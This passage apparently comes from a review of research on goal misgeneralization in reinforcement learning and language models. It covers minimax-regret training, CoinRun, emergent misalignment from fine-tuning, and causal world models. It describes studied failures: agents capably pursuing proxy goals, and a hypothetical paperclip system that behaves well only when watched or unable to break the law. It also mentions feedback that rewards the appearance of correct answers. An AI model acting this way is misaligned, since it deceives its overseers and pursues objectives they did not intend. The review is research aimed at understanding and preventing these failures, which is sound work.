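
Here $\Lambda$ is any mixture of the available levels. In the same illustration, an adversary could show the proxy-seeking agent only distinguishing levels, where its regret exceeds 0.5, far above the tolerance of 0.02. Any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in deployment, for any mixture of the available levels.

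The 2021 preprint had described robustness as the best worst-case *reward* rather than regret, and the difference matters. Suppose one maze has no route to the cheese. Every agent earns 0 there, so good and bad agents have the same worst-case reward of 0. Every agent's regret in that maze is also 0, but the proxy-seeking agent has high regret in other mazes, so its worst-case regret is high. In an appendix, the team showed that training for worst-case reward can permit goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little reward to any agent.

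The team built three grid worlds and varied $\alpha$, the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, from one in 100,000 to one in 10. In one world, the proxy was a dish that held the cheese during training. The table shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before ordinary training produced the intended goal.

| Environment | Share of distinguishing levels needed | Training runs per setting |
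|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 10% | 8 |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | 3 |
| Keys and chests | 10% | 5 |

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training failed. These methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them more often, which greatly increased the share of distinguishing levels the agent saw. The most advanced method also edits stored levels to make similar ones. It worked in all three environments at every share above zero when the team gave it the exact best possible reward for each level.

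Designers will rarely have that figure, so the practical alternative is to use the highest reward any agent has so far earned on the level. In the keys-and-chests game, where agents seldom earn a high reward on distinguishing levels by luck, this estimate was so poor that the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

The guarantee also has limits that a dataset-shift researcher would recognize. It holds only if distinguishing levels exist in the adversary's search space and the reward is correct on them. With $\alpha = 0$, the methods could avoid the failure only if the edits could create such levels. For cases where no such levels are available before deployment, the team suggested other approaches, such as the one Trinh and colleagues had tried.

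Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the problem to shortcut learning, citing Geirhos and colleagues, but emphasized "shortcut reward functions, rather than shortcut policies". They credited a 2018 blog post by Paul Christiano with the distinction between "benign" failures, in which an agent stops being capable, and "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective. The ICML paper had credited two texts from a year later for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also wrote that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels had prevented the failure in CoinRun, but the ICML paper had found that this greatly reduced the failure without eliminating it.

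The table compares the three follow-ups to the early experiments. None of them cites Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues or Arjovsky and colleagues.

| Paper | Related research it cites | Main method it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* | D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification; a similar study of language models | Retraining with new random seeds |
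| Trinh and colleagues | Two recent works on distribution shift in robotics and reinforcement learning | Anomaly detection |
| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | Geirhos and colleagues on shortcuts; Kirk's survey; two papers on spurious correlations in classifiers | Minimax regret, from statistical decision theory |

### Language models in 2026

Recent papers on language models tend to cite the early work as background to other failures. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites both early papers under the heading "Unintended Misgeneralization", then discusses fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on narrower data. Fine-tuning a model on harmful advice, for example, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This generalization is surprising, but it differs from CoinRun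 because the training data already rewarded bad behaviour.

*Privacy Collapse* (2026), on how harmless-looking fine-tuning can damage a model's handling of private information, cites the DeepMind paper. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) cites the ICML paper and a 2022 paper from mainstream generalization research, by Ananya Kumar and others, on why fine-tuned models can do worse out of distribution.

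*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agents built on language models, defines goal misgeneralization as achieving the intended objectives in the training distribution but pursuing a different objective in deployment. The definition doesn't mention that the system must remain capable in deployment. The review's example is feedback that rewards the appearance of a correct answer, which is again closer to a flawed reward than to goal misgeneralization. The review makes a stronger point about long tasks, where a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions before anyone notices. Models that check each step of an agent's reasoning can catch local errors, mainly in mathematics, but the evidence does not show that they would catch an agent following the wrong objective throughout.

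### Defining failures by behaviour

A more recent research agenda by one of the researchers behind the mentor experiment describes much of AI safety as a problem of distribution shift. Its author argues that developers presumably would not release a system that had behaved badly in training, so bad behaviour in use probably comes from some difference between training and use. The author allows for exceptions, such as harm from several individually safe agents acting together.

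The author calls a system aligned in a given situation if it behaves well there, and asks whether the good behaviour carries over to other situations. On this view, it is a mistake to define alignment only by a system's true goal. Suppose designers want a system to make as many paperclips as it can within the law, and it learns only to make as many as it can. If it has no chance to break the law, or if people are watching, it may act exactly as they want. Calling it misaligned in that setting means appealing to an internal goal that nobody can observe directly and that may not be coherent. By the author's definition, deception is a failure under one particular shift, from supervised to unsupervised settings.

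This framing is easier to test than the ICML definition because it needs no prior over possible goals. But it groups an agent that runs past the coin with one that gets stuck, unless researchers separately record each agent's competence. The author accepts that trying to be safe and failing is different from not trying to be safe, and offers the framing as a complement to describing agents in terms of goals.

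The proposed remedy is to detect unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously, by asking for help or doing nothing. For example, a coffee-making robot that has only worked on clear surfaces may find a vase in its way. Its training doesn't settle whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so it can't work out what to do, however skilled it is. D'Amour and colleagues would call this underspecification.

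Detection remains the weak point, since in further tests on CoinRun and the maze, sophisticated detectors did worse than simply asking for help when a level was taking too long. The author also wrote that, as far as they knew, researchers had demonstrated goal misgeneralization only in video games. This leaves out Gopher's needless questions in the DeepMind paper, though those were far less worrying than the failures that motivate the agenda.

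### Citations from neighbouring fields

Researchers who study causality and spurious correlations also cite the early papers, sometimes for narrow points. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) studied correlations that an agent creates by its own behaviour. In one maze, the agent saw a green or purple signal at the start and had to reach the goal of the same colour. Once it had learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it could forget the signal and choose the goal from its location alone.

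The correlation between the agent's location and the signal depended entirely on the agent's policy, so an agent that wandered at random would have learned little about the signal from its location. When Suau and colleagues added ice that made agents slip from one path to the other, the agents' performance dropped. An agent that slipped would presumably follow its new path to the wrong goal. This looks much like competent misgeneralization, but Suau and colleagues called the behavior a habit and did not attribute a goal to the agent.

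The later papers cite Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues on changing distributions and Beery and colleagues on shortcuts. They cite the ICML paper for showing that agents may use features of the environment as proxies, but distinguish their own work from it because the ICML team introduced its correlations deliberately. They also cite Song and colleagues, whose work was the precedent in reinforcement learning that the CoinRun team had missed.

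*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses the early work even more narrowly. Its main theorem applies to an agent that keeps its regret low across a large set of distribution shifts. One can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from such an agent's choices alone, and for small regret the model's error grows in proportion to the regret. Since any such agent's policy contains this information, the agent must have learned a causal model in some form.

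The theorem covers shifts that change a variable by a fixed rule, such as $X \mapsto X + k$, which moves an object $k$ steps. Richens and Everitt cite the DeepMind paper as an example of moving objects this way. They don't use its claims about goals, and they don't cite the ICML paper. They do cite invariant risk minimization and Pearl and Bareinboim's work on transportability. Their result describes what successful generalization requires, so it doesn't explain why an agent that fails to generalize might still act competently. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment in ways that affect its reward. This excludes most reinforcement learning, including CoinRun, although they expect the result to extend further. The minimax team later used the same measure, regret across many shifts, without citing them.

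Other researchers treat the old and new terms as nearly interchangeable. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents that learn to play Pong by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which works because the game makes that paddle follow the ball. It cites the 2021 preprint and the ICML paper on misaligned goals for this behaviour, along with Geirhos and colleagues on shortcut learning.

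*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more reserved about the ICML paper's division between capabilities and goals. It calls the division "a sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint", but says its own research did not start from it. The paper studies agents that propose their own targets and then judge whether they can reach them. Judging a target takes capability, because the agent has to understand what it can do. Better judgement also makes the agent less likely to pursue a bad target, so one improvement can reduce both failures of capability and failures of goals.

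*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar problem in language-model agents, using the older term "shortcut learning". Agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to choose tools because of superficial cues in the prompt rather than because the task needed them. The effect largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. In two of the minimax team's grid worlds, by comparison, the wrong goal persisted until about 10% of levels contradicted it. Rewarding agents for using tools only when necessary removed the shortcuts without hurting performance. The experiments also suggested that agents may become more prone to these shortcuts as they get better at using a tool, which is close to the ICML team's warning about capable agents.
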